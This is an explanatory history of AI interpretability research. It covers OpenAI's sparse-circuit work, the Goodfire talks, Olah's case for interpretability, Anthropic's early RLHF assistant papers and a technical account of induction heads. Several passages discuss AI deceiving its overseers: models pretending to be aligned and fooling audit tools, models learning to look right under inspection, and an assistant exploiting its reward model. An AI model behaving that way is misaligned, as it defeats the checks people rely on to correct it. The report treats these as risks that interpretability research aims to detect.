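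They then chose simple tasks and removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance on each one. In one task, a model trained on Python code had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in full. Neurons in an early layer detect quotation marks and whether they are single or double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position, and the model outputs the matching mark.

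The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The second test goes further than the Clarity team's handmade curve detectors because it shows that the model relies on the circuit.

A model with so few connections needs far more computing power to match an ordinary one's ability. The models in this study were much smaller than commercial ones, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had left large parts of them unexplained. The method makes models built for study easier to understand, but it does not show how to examine a product such as ChatGPT.

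Anthropic had also tried to make models easier to interpret. Its earlier SoLU design changed how neurons compute their activations, but by April 2024 Olah and Adam Jermyn had concluded that it was not the right approach. They still set up a small working group on more interpretable designs, because they thought effort spent on a model's design might save much more effort later. The two companies therefore had similar technical ideas. The clearer difference was that Anthropic had kept a growing team on the subject since 2021.

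### The talks with Goodfire

Cammarata later left OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that counts Anthropic among its investors. In November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer.

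Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. OpenAI was considering a purchase that would have brought back Cammarata, one of the people who had stayed when Olah left.

The sale did not happen. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The two companies agreed on a narrower arrangement instead. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards.

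Goodfire's researchers are to work inside OpenAI, using their own software to analyse its models' internals. In the text Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the main objective is to monitor training runs, find faults in them and improve alignment. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use the results to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

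That is a fair description. A contractor that helps fix a training run can be very useful to the developer without giving the public an independent judgement of the model. In September Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI bases each organisation's access on what its assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training.

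## Why Anthropic funded interpretability alongside assistant training

Anthropic was a new company with 17 employees, no office and no product when Olah described it to 80,000 Hours in 2021. He said it was "making a big bet on interpretability", which was unusual for an AI lab, and was also studying human feedback. He couldn't yet name a system that interpretability had fixed, so the founders were betting on what they expected from future research. Olah had developed many of those expectations at OpenAI.

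### Four routes from understanding to safety

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by another safety researcher, Evan Hubinger (2019), is the fullest early account of Olah's reasoning. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah and warned that it was his own interpretation, but Olah replied publicly that it described his views pretty accurately. The account lists four ways in which interpretability could make AI safer, in Olah's order of importance.

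The first reason was auditing. Before releasing a model, its developer would use interpretability tools to check what it had learned. If the model had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, the developer would discard it and train another. Olah called this a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot. To make audits reliable, the Clarity team tested its methods with a game. One researcher altered a network, for example so that it classified images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher then had to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger added that the mulligan works only as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

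The second route was better design. Researchers mostly improve models by trying things and keeping whatever raises benchmark scores. If they understood why a design worked, they would also have a better idea of how it could fail. Olah also expected this understanding to change the field's habits. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise anything is missing, but after seeing one bridge built using structural analysis, they would notice its absence in the others.

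Third, people could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and several co-authors had made this argument in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, well before Anthropic existed. The article pointed out that human feedback may miss a problem that rarely shows in a model's behaviour during training. It also warned that a model trained on feedback about how it reached its answers might learn to look right in the researchers' interface without being right.

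That warning creates a conflict between the first route and the third. An audit is good evidence partly because nobody has trained the model to pass it. Once a developer rewards a model for how a particular tool reads its activations, a clean result from that tool is weaker evidence.

The last route was "microscope AI", a term coined by Olah's colleague Cammarata. People would study what a model had learned and act on that knowledge themselves, instead of letting the model act. For example, a microscope would give people access to the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate, rather than just its translations. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act on their own, and he placed most of his hope in the other routes.

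All of this depends on interpretability still working on much more capable models. Olah drew a curve showing how he expected interpretability to change as models improved. Very simple models, such as a linear regression with a few coefficients, are easy to understand. Somewhat more capable ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for clear concepts. Models then become easier to understand until they reach roughly human performance. Beyond that point, he expected their concepts to stay clear but become more alien to people, making the models harder to interpret again.

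Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. This supports only one rising part of the curve, and the peak near human level was a guess. An explanation built from clear concepts could also still be long. Olah compared a full account of a network to human-readable source code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

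### Partial success and the case for a new lab

By 2021 Olah was also describing what interpretability could achieve if it only partly succeeded. At best, he told 80,000 Hours, researchers would understand everything inside a very powerful system and could be confident that it wasn't lying or manipulating anyone. If that proved too ambitious, they might understand one part of the model, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it was being manipulative. Failing that, they might have some chance of catching problems and trying again. Even if they couldn't trust their tools on the final system, the problems they found in earlier ones would help society see how common such problems were.

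Interpretability research is easier to justify because it doesn't have to succeed completely to be useful. It is also less likely to fail outright, because almost any discovery counts as some success. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often an audit misses a dangerous model. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an audit catches half of the dangerous ones without raising false alarms. A model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. That is better than 10%, but it would be a poor basis for releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe.

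Olah argued for a lab that trains its own large models because he thought society was going to build larger models whatever Anthropic did, and that large models have problems smaller ones don't. For example, some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions even though other tests showed they had the right ones. Smaller models could barely produce coherent text, so researchers couldn't study this problem in them.

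Safety researchers who wait for other people's models work on old ones. Olah estimated the delay at one to three years, with academic groups waiting longest. Even inside a company that trains large models, researchers who don't work closely with the training team might be six months to a year behind. Large models are expensive to run and need special software, and the people who know how to handle them are often the ones who train them. If the most valuable safety research can be done only on the most powerful systems, just before they become dangerous, removing this delay gives researchers more time when they most need it.

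This is a good argument for doing safety research inside a lab with large models, but OpenAI was already such a lab. Olah's example of research that needed such access was the study of CLIP, which he did at OpenAI. By his figures, moving to a more integrated lab would save a year at most. Access therefore can't be the whole reason for starting a new company.

The founders' desire for control over company strategy is a better explanation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei said the founders had been making a "focused bet" on scaling and safety within a larger organisation. They wanted a company that could make all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind.

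The access argument also applies less to interpretability than to assistants. A small model can't hold a useful conversation, so there is little point in training it to be a helpful assistant. Interpretability research can begin with small models or models that others have trained. Olah recommended it to researchers with small budgets for this reason, and Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that universities could do some of the work. Researchers still need large models to test whether their methods and findings hold at that scale.

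### The first assistants

Anthropic published its first assistant research in December 2021, the same month as its first paper on transformer circuits. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these criteria partly because they are simple and memorable, but acknowledged that the criteria can conflict, as when a user wants help with something dangerous.

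They began with about the simplest method available. Two researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, totaling 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text in front of each user's message and did not change the model's weights. They tested the method on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, using about 200 pairs of answers that they had written themselves. With the prompt, models picked the better answer in each pair more often, and larger models tended to improve more. Models also did better on the questions about harm, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

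A common worry was that making a model safer would make it less capable, an effect known as the alignment tax. The prompt made small models worse at programming, apparently by confusing them, but it made the two largest better. This gave Askell and colleagues some evidence that results from small models alone would have misled them.

They also compared imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good behaviour, with preference modelling, in which it learns from comparisons, as the reward model in RLHF does. Preference modelling did much better on tasks where quality varies along a scale, such as summarising an article, but had little advantage where an answer simply passes or fails, as when code is run against tests. Helpfulness is mostly a matter of degree, so this was a reason to collect human comparisons for the assistant.

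The paper also contained an early sign that human judges could be unreliable. In about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons, contractors increasingly preferred larger models up to 13 billion parameters but rated the 13-billion and 52-billion models about the same. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two were equally capable, and blamed the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly. The paper left open how likely people were to detect alignment failures in more capable models.

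In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the full RLHF procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers collected about 162,000 comparisons in three batches.

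| Model that wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to behave as if it had the 2021 prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Same model, with a preference model picking the best of several responses (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The weekly replacements were the main change from earlier work. As the assistant improved, crowdworkers compared better responses, and the preference model learned to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

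RLHF lowered the smaller models' scores on standard language tests, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on almost all of them. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues cautioned that this result might not reflect performance on real tasks and that nobody had been trying to make the assistant fail. On the 2021 test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, their preference model chose the better answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people.

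The preference model's errors on that test are more informative than the average because they show the weakness in scoring only outputs. It made three confident mistakes, all failures of honesty. In the worst, it strongly preferred a fluent explanation of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors over a reply that admitted not knowing. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so the replies differed from the model-written text the preference model had learned from. But crowdworkers made similar mistakes, often preferring responses with web links that didn't work, even though their instructions told them that lying isn't helpful.

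Bai and colleagues also measured how far training could raise the reward before it became unreliable. They split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, then trained an assistant against the first model and scored it with both. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, which suggests the assistant was exploiting errors specific to the model that rewarded it.

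For much of training, the gain in reward Δr also followed a simple rule:

$$\Delta r \approx c\,\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

Here π is the trained assistant, π₀ is the model it started from, c is a constant, and D_KL measures how much their output probabilities differ. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times as much divergence from the original model.

A second preference model is a useful but limited check. It can expose errors that come from one half of the data, but not errors common to both, such as a preference for fluent but false answers, because the same crowdworkers produced both halves.

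### Checks that fail in different ways

In March 2022, Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute why Anthropic wanted several different methods. If one method catches 90% of the bad things a model does, a second that catches the same 90% adds nothing. But if the second method catches 90% and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, gets past both. He called this the P-squared problem and gave reward modelling, interpretability and adversarial training as examples of different views of a model.

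This is the clearest early statement of how the two lines of research were meant to fit, with human feedback shaping a model and interpretability checking the result. How much the second check adds depends on how independent it is. If two methods each miss a fraction p of problems and their misses have correlation ρ, the fraction that gets past both is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With p at 10%, this gives Amodei's 1% if there is no correlation and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. Interpretability uses different evidence from human feedback, but its errors may overlap with the raters' errors. Researchers tend to look for the kinds of misbehaviour they already suspect, so both methods may miss a problem nobody has thought of.

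The second method's strength matters as much as its independence. If interpretability caught only one problem in ten, it would cut the share of problems that get through from 10% to 9%, even if it were completely independent of the first method. Amodei's example assumed two methods that each catch 90%, and he gave no estimate for interpretability. The argument shows why a good white-box method would be valuable, but provides little evidence about the chance of developing one.

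His reason for Anthropic in particular to fund interpretability was that an extra researcher would probably make more difference there than in human feedback. Several organisations already worked on human feedback, including OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, but he knew of no other large, organised effort to reverse-engineer language models. He also thought it would be bad for the field to depend for long on one team or one person, so Anthropic had released some of its tools and about 15 hours of video explaining its first transformer paper.

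### The bet in "Core Views"

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on March 8, 2023, made these ideas official strategy. The company did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned for three kinds of scenario.

- In optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. The main remaining dangers are misuse and social disruption.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible, but enough research can prevent it. At the harder end of this range, interpretability seemed to Anthropic to be its best bet.
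- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic's role would then be to gather the evidence and help to stop its development.

The essay compares two kinds of safety research to a blue team, which defends a system, and a red team, which looks for its weaknesses. RLHF belongs to the blue team because it is meant to make models behave well. Interpretability belongs to the red team, along with other work that tests whether such training has succeeded.

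The main argument for funding both is that models could pretend to be aligned. Suppose training improves until models appear aligned even in very hard tests, including ones designed to tempt them to misbehave. That could be an optimistic scenario in which training has worked, or a very pessimistic one in which the models are pretending. Anthropic thought that telling these apart was nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult with interpretability". On this view, interpretability becomes more important as assistant training improves, because better training removes the visible failures that would warn of a problem.

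This is a stronger argument than the one from P-squared, since it identifies a case that behavioural tests can't settle. But it depends on interpretability being able to recognise deception in a large model, and the essay's evidence fell far short of that. It cited the circuits in image models, some success with small language models, and a mechanism behind part of language models' ability to learn from their prompts. These results suggested that parts of networks can be understood, but none involved detecting a deceptive model. Anthropic was open about this, calling interpretability a "big, risky bet" and saying it would change direction if other work looked more promising.

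The essay describes interpretability as one of six areas of safety research, a more modest place in the company than the word "bet" might suggest. Anthropic thought that using AI to help people supervise AI might be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities.

### What the founders said in 2021 and what they recalled later

In April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that when he and his colleagues founded Anthropic, they decided to make interpretability "a central part of the new company's direction" and to focus it on language models. He compared interpretability to a medical scan and training to a drug. A doctor scans a patient to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, then scans again to see whether the treatment is working.

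The decision is well supported, because Olah described the same bet in 2021, when the company was months old. The reasons need more careful dating because they were stated at different times. Olah's four routes and the idea of giving feedback on a model's reasoning predate the company, and he made the access argument within its first year. Amodei gave the P-squared argument in public about a year after the founding. The argument about telling good behaviour from deception appeared in the company's strategy two years after the founding, and the medical comparison appeared after four.

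The founders' public statements up to 2021 suggest that they planned to study large models, develop interpretability and human feedback together, and see what each could do. This was a looser plan than later accounts suggest. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he didn't have a very confident view of the safety problem and had often been wrong about it. The detailed division of labour between training and checking became public only after Anthropic had begun building both, though the founders may well have discussed it privately in 2020.

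### Other reasons to fund it

The most obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic funded interpretability because one of its founders already worked on it. Olah had led the Clarity team, and it would have been strange for him to drop his research programme after helping to start a company. The same explanation fits assistant training, since Amodei and Tom Brown had helped to develop learning from human preferences in 2017. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that some of the founders were excited about interpretability and others about reward learning. This is roughly what one would expect if the founders had simply continued their earlier work.

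This probably explains much of how the programme began, but less of why the company kept expanding it, to a team of 17 by April 2024. It is also compatible with the safety argument, because Olah had chosen the research partly for safety reasons.

Anthropic may have funded interpretability partly to help with recruitment. According to Hubinger, Olah was already trying in 2019 to attract neuroscientists and systems biologists, who could expect easier experiments and many undiscovered results. Interpretability also gave people who cared about safety a reason to join a company that trained large models. But when 80,000 Hours asked in 2021 which jobs mattered most, Olah named two engineering roles and one in security, and said the computing cluster was why engineers were needed. Interpretability would have been an indirect way to recruit for those jobs.

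The commercial motive is easier to document. Olah said in the same interview that AI's economic value had once depended on whether models were capable at all, but that the obstacle was becoming that nobody could trust them or understand how they worked. Anthropic hoped that a company good at making reliable systems could profit from that skill. Amodei was more direct in 2025, writing that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. His example was mortgage assessments, for which the law can require an explanation.

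The profit motive explains Anthropic's work on assistants much better than its work on interpretability. An assistant that people prefer is close to being a product. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that RLHF generates economic value and that people in AI safety debated whether it "really" was safety research. It argued that later safety methods build on RLHF and that developers have a reason to adopt methods that are useful. Interpretability had no comparable use in 2021, when the company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its cluster and had no revenue from products.

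Jaan Tallinn, an investor who cares a lot about AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round, and the other investors were individuals rather than venture capital firms. Such funders could support research with no early return. They also gave the company a reason to have a visible safety programme, and interpretability is easy to present as one. This is the best argument that Anthropic funded interpretability for public relations, but it is hard to test, because a company would publish its results whether its safety programme was sincere or meant partly to impress. Releasing tools that competitors could use is some evidence of sincerity.

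These motives are compatible. Most plausibly, Olah brought his programme with him to Anthropic, the safety argument gave his colleagues a reason to make it central, and sympathetic funders made it affordable. At that stage, Anthropic only hoped that the work would have commercial value.

### Whether training large models speeds up the race

The most serious objection is that by training models among the most capable in existence, Anthropic might encourage other companies to move faster, leaving less time for safety research. If so, the harm could outweigh anything Anthropic learned.

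Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had a lot of sympathy for this concern. He didn't think progress in AI was harmful in itself, but he worried about races in which companies cut corners. His main reply was that large models were coming anyway and safety research needed access to them. He added that if large models were too dangerous to build, society would need compelling evidence before it agreed to a dramatic slowdown, and researchers could get that evidence only by working with large models. He also thought it would be a great failure to miss out on what safe AI could do about problems such as global poverty.

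He then suggested weighing the downsides by comparing a lab that spends 5% of its effort on safety with Anthropic, which might spend 50% or 70%. He also assumed that access to large models makes safety research more effective, perhaps by a factor of 20. At 50%, Anthropic would produce 200 times as much safety research for the same total effort (0.5 × 20 ÷ 0.05).

Olah offered these numbers as an illustration, and he doubted that safety and capabilities could be separated so neatly. But most of the calculated advantage comes from the factor of 20, which applies equally to other companies with large models. Compared with one of those, Anthropic's advantage falls to 10. The calculation also leaves out the downside in question, which is how much Anthropic speeds up everyone else. Olah recognised that this depends on how a lab behaves, including whether its models are slightly smaller or larger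 than the biggest existing ones, and whether it publishes dry technical results or flashy demonstrations.

The premise that large models were inevitable is also weaker coming from Anthropic's founders, because their work had helped create the conditions they cited as a reason for continuing. Anthropic noted that members of its founding team had developed scaling laws, which predict how models improve as they grow, and had led the effort to train GPT-3. In 2022 Amodei pointed out that organisations in several countries had since built models of GPT-3's size. That could mean such models were coming regardless, or that GPT-3 had shown others what to build.

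Early on, Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic should build models "reasonably close to state of the art" but should not race ahead or stir up excitement about giant models. The company initially followed this approach, training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and using it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Holding back a product for most of a year was a sacrifice for a young company, though ending the delay had fewer drawbacks once competitors had caught up.

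Critics doubted that this restraint would last. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, the researcher Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it didn't discuss incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed much more justification. In the essay, Anthropic does mention the trade-off and promises commitments that outsiders could check, but it doesn't explain why a company with investors to repay would keep them.

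In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed moves by Anthropic that looked like acceleration, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a team designing its own chips. He also cited a revised safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse and support for state regulation when it was politically unpopular. He said Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry, and that this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

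In the founders' early argument, as Amodei described it in 2022, safety researchers needed models close to the best to avoid a delay of one to three years. Setting standards from the frontier requires more, because a company has to keep up with or overtake every competitor, and that gives the others a reason to speed up. Calvin's list also included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better.

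## The first transformer results: small models and induction heads

Anthropic's founders had argued that safety researchers need large models, but the company's first interpretability paper is about very small ones. Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse engineer language models as the Clarity team had done with InceptionV1, and they chose to start with the simplest transformers and work upwards. They analysed models with zero, one or two attention layers and no MLP layers.

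The team left out the MLP layers because it needed a new way to interpret attention heads, which had no counterpart in image networks, and the mathematics is much cleaner with attention layers alone. It had also made little progress on MLP layers, which it admitted was a major weakness of the work. It made smaller simplifications too, such as ignoring a step that rescales the residual stream before it enters each layer.

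### A transformer as a sum

The method depends on writing the model's output as a sum of contributions. The vector t_i represents the token at position i as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place. The embedding matrix W_E turns this list into the starting vector of the residual stream. Each attention head h then adds a vector h(x)_i to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into logits, a score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

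$$\text{logits}_i = W_U \Big( W_E\, t_i + \sum_h h(x)_i \Big)$$

The sum covers every head in every layer. Heads read from the stream and write to it by matrix multiplication, so a researcher can multiply one head's output weights by a later head's input weights. The product shows how strongly the later head picks up what the earlier one wrote, even if many layers separate them. Elhage and colleagues named these products virtual weights.

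The Anthropic team needed virtual weights because the individual entries of the residual stream have no meaning by themselves. If you rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that read from and write to it to match, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. In a full-size transformer the stream is also crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has entries. The Clarity team could start from neurons, but in the small transformers only the input tokens and the output predictions had a known meaning, so the Anthropic team traced paths from one to the other.

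### Where a head looks and what it copies

Textbooks describe an attention head with four matrices. Two of them, W_Q and W_K, turn the current token's vector into a "query" and each available token's vector into a "key". The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head pays to that token. The other two, W_V and W_O, determine what the head takes from the tokens it attends to and how it writes this into the current token's stream. In symbols, the attention that position i pays to position j and the resulting output are

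$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where softmax converts the matching scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

W_Q and W_K always occur as one product, which Elhage and colleagues called the QK circuit, and W_O and W_V as another, the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them. Software keeps the four matrices separate because multiplying them out would make the model extremely slow to run, but the two products are easier to understand.

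The split also lets researchers study each half separately. They can run the model once, record every head's attention weights, and then hold those weights fixed. The logits of an attention-only model are then a linear function of the input tokens, which is about the simplest kind of function.

### What zero and one layers can do

A model with no layers computes only W_U W_E t_i, so it can learn only bigram statistics, or how likely each token is to follow another.

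With one attention layer, putting the formula for a head into the sum gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

This step is called the path expansion. Each term is a path from an input token to the prediction. The first term is the direct path, which bypasses the heads and handles bigrams. Each of the other terms contains the matrix W_U W_OV W_E, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entries show how much attending to a given token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. A similar table, built from the QK circuit, shows how strongly each token attends to every other. The weights of a one-layer model can therefore be read directly as relationships between tokens.

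Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens in which the first can be any distance before the other two. For example, if "Israel" appears somewhere earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Most of the heads specialise in copying, raising the probability of tokens that have already appeared, in places where those tokens would plausibly fit. By the team's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did this.

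The tables also explain a kind of mistake. A head can learn that "keep" followed later by "in" suggests "mind", and that "keep" followed later by "at" suggests "bay". But the QK circuit stores only how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit only how much "keep" raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". The head has no way to link "mind" to "in" alone, so it also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The team often found such errors in the weights. It saw them as an early example of using interpretability to understand a model's failures, but did not measure how much they harmed the model's predictions.

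Whether this counts as understanding the model depends on what the explanation is for. With a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to that of someone reading the weights of an enormous linear regression, who knows how the algorithm works but can't hold all the weights in their head. That would be a serious limitation for an audit, even of a model this simple.

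### Two layers and the induction head

A second layer allows heads to build on each other, because second-layer heads read a stream that the first layer has already written to. The earlier head's output can affect the later head's query, its key or the information it copies. The team called these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change which tokens the later head attends to. V-composition acts somewhat like an extra head that moves information in two steps.

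To find out whether the two-hop paths mattered, the team recorded all the attention weights, ran the model again with those weights fixed and the two-hop paths blocked, and found that the predictions became only slightly worse. Most of the benefit came from individual heads in the second layer. Several of these heads took their keys from the same first-layer head, which mainly attended to the previous token. The team named these second-layer heads induction heads.

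Their function is to continue a pattern that has occurred before. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. A repeated name shows how. The team tested its models on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, in which the surname Dursley takes up three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". Take a simpler text of nine tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
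|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | D | urs | ley | was | proud | . | Mrs | D |

The model now has to predict token 10.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head looks one place back from every position and copies what it finds. The stream at position 3 now holds two facts: this token is "urs", and the token before it was "D". Position 4 likewise records that the token before it was "urs".

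2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 9 forms a query from the current token, "D". It compares this query with keys based on the copied information about previous tokens. Position 3 matches, because the token before it was "D".

3. The head attends to position 3. If that match scores 6 and the other eight positions score 0, position 3 receives 98% of the attention.

4. The OV circuit copies the token at position 3 and raises the logit of "urs". Once "urs" is in place as token 10, the same steps lead to position 4 and raise the logit of "ley".

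The trick is that the keys are shifted by one place. The head searches for "D" but lands on whatever followed "D" last time. In the algebra, the part of the matching score that does this is

$$\text{score}_{ij} \approx (W_E\, t_i)^{\top}\; W_{QK}^{\text{induction}}\; W_{OV}^{\text{previous}}\; W_E\, t_{j-1}$$

which is large when the current token t_i is the same as the token before position j. One layer isn't enough for this, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, because the first "urs" and the second "D" initially have no information in common. Something has to record at "urs" that "D" came before it, and only then can another head use the record.

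A skip-trigram head can copy only where it has learned that one token plausibly follows another, but an induction head works for any tokens. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested their induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, a kind of text that would not have appeared in the model's training data. The heads still attended to the right places. The weights also supported the explanation. For every induction head, the matrix that should match tokens with themselves and the matrix that should copy them both had the expected form, according to the measure the team had used to identify copying heads. The team had chosen these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head, which did not guarantee that the connection would have the right form.

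This is the transformer equivalent of the curve circuit, and in some ways a better result, because the explanation covers the whole path from input tokens to prediction. The team later found a bug in the software that produced the diagram of how the heads combine. The corrected diagram showed more composition, with two of the induction heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The main circuit was still present, but the model was not as simple as the paper had reported.

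Anthropic's researchers saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 produce the same behaviour in another way, by using positions. An earlier head attends to the previous "D" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Observing that a head continues repeated text therefore doesn't show which circuit it belongs to.

### The hypothesis about in-context learning

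Anthropic's next paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, March 2022), made a much bolder claim, proposing that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. A language model usually predicts the later part of a document better than the beginning, because it has more text to go on. Researchers call this in-context learning, since the model adapts to what it is reading while its weights stay the same.

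Literal copying could not explain that much, so the hypothesis included a looser form of copying. An induction head in a large model might find an earlier token similar to the current one and predict something similar to what followed it. When translating from French to English, for example, it could find the French word that matches the current English word and produce the English equivalent of the next French word.

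Reading the weights was not practical in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's logit. They measured how these heads formed during training in 34 models. Some had between one and six layers, with or without MLPs. The six largest ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters and came from the series that Askell and colleagues had used in Anthropic's first assistant research.

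They measured in-context learning by the loss, which for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Their score is the average loss at the 500th token of a document minus the average loss at the 50th:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra text. Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which a model reads a few worked examples of a task in its prompt and then solves a new example. The team chose the loss because it is more general and does not depend on a choice of tasks.

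### Six arguments

The first argument was that induction heads formed in the same short period, early in training, in which in-context learning suddenly appeared. In models with at least two layers, the gap between the two losses was below 0.15 before this period, then rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The overall loss also briefly fell faster during this period, leaving a visible bump in the training curve. The one-layer model showed none of these changes.

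Predictions of individual tokens changed as one would expect if models were learning to copy. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

But Olsson and colleagues pointed out that these events could have a common cause. Models might learn at this moment to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form. They had also saved the large models at only about 15 points in training, so a coincidence in timing was weaker evidence for those models.

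For the second argument they changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion α that the model learned:

$$k_j' = \alpha\, k_j + (1 - \alpha)\, k_{j-1}$$

This change provides the one-place shift that normally requires a previous-token head, so a single layer can form an induction head. In-context learning then appeared in a one-layer model, and earlier than usual in a two-layer model. This is better evidence than timing alone, because the team changed one thing and correctly predicted the effect on another. It shows that induction heads are enough to produce the sudden improvement in small models, but it does not rule out other mechanisms in large models.

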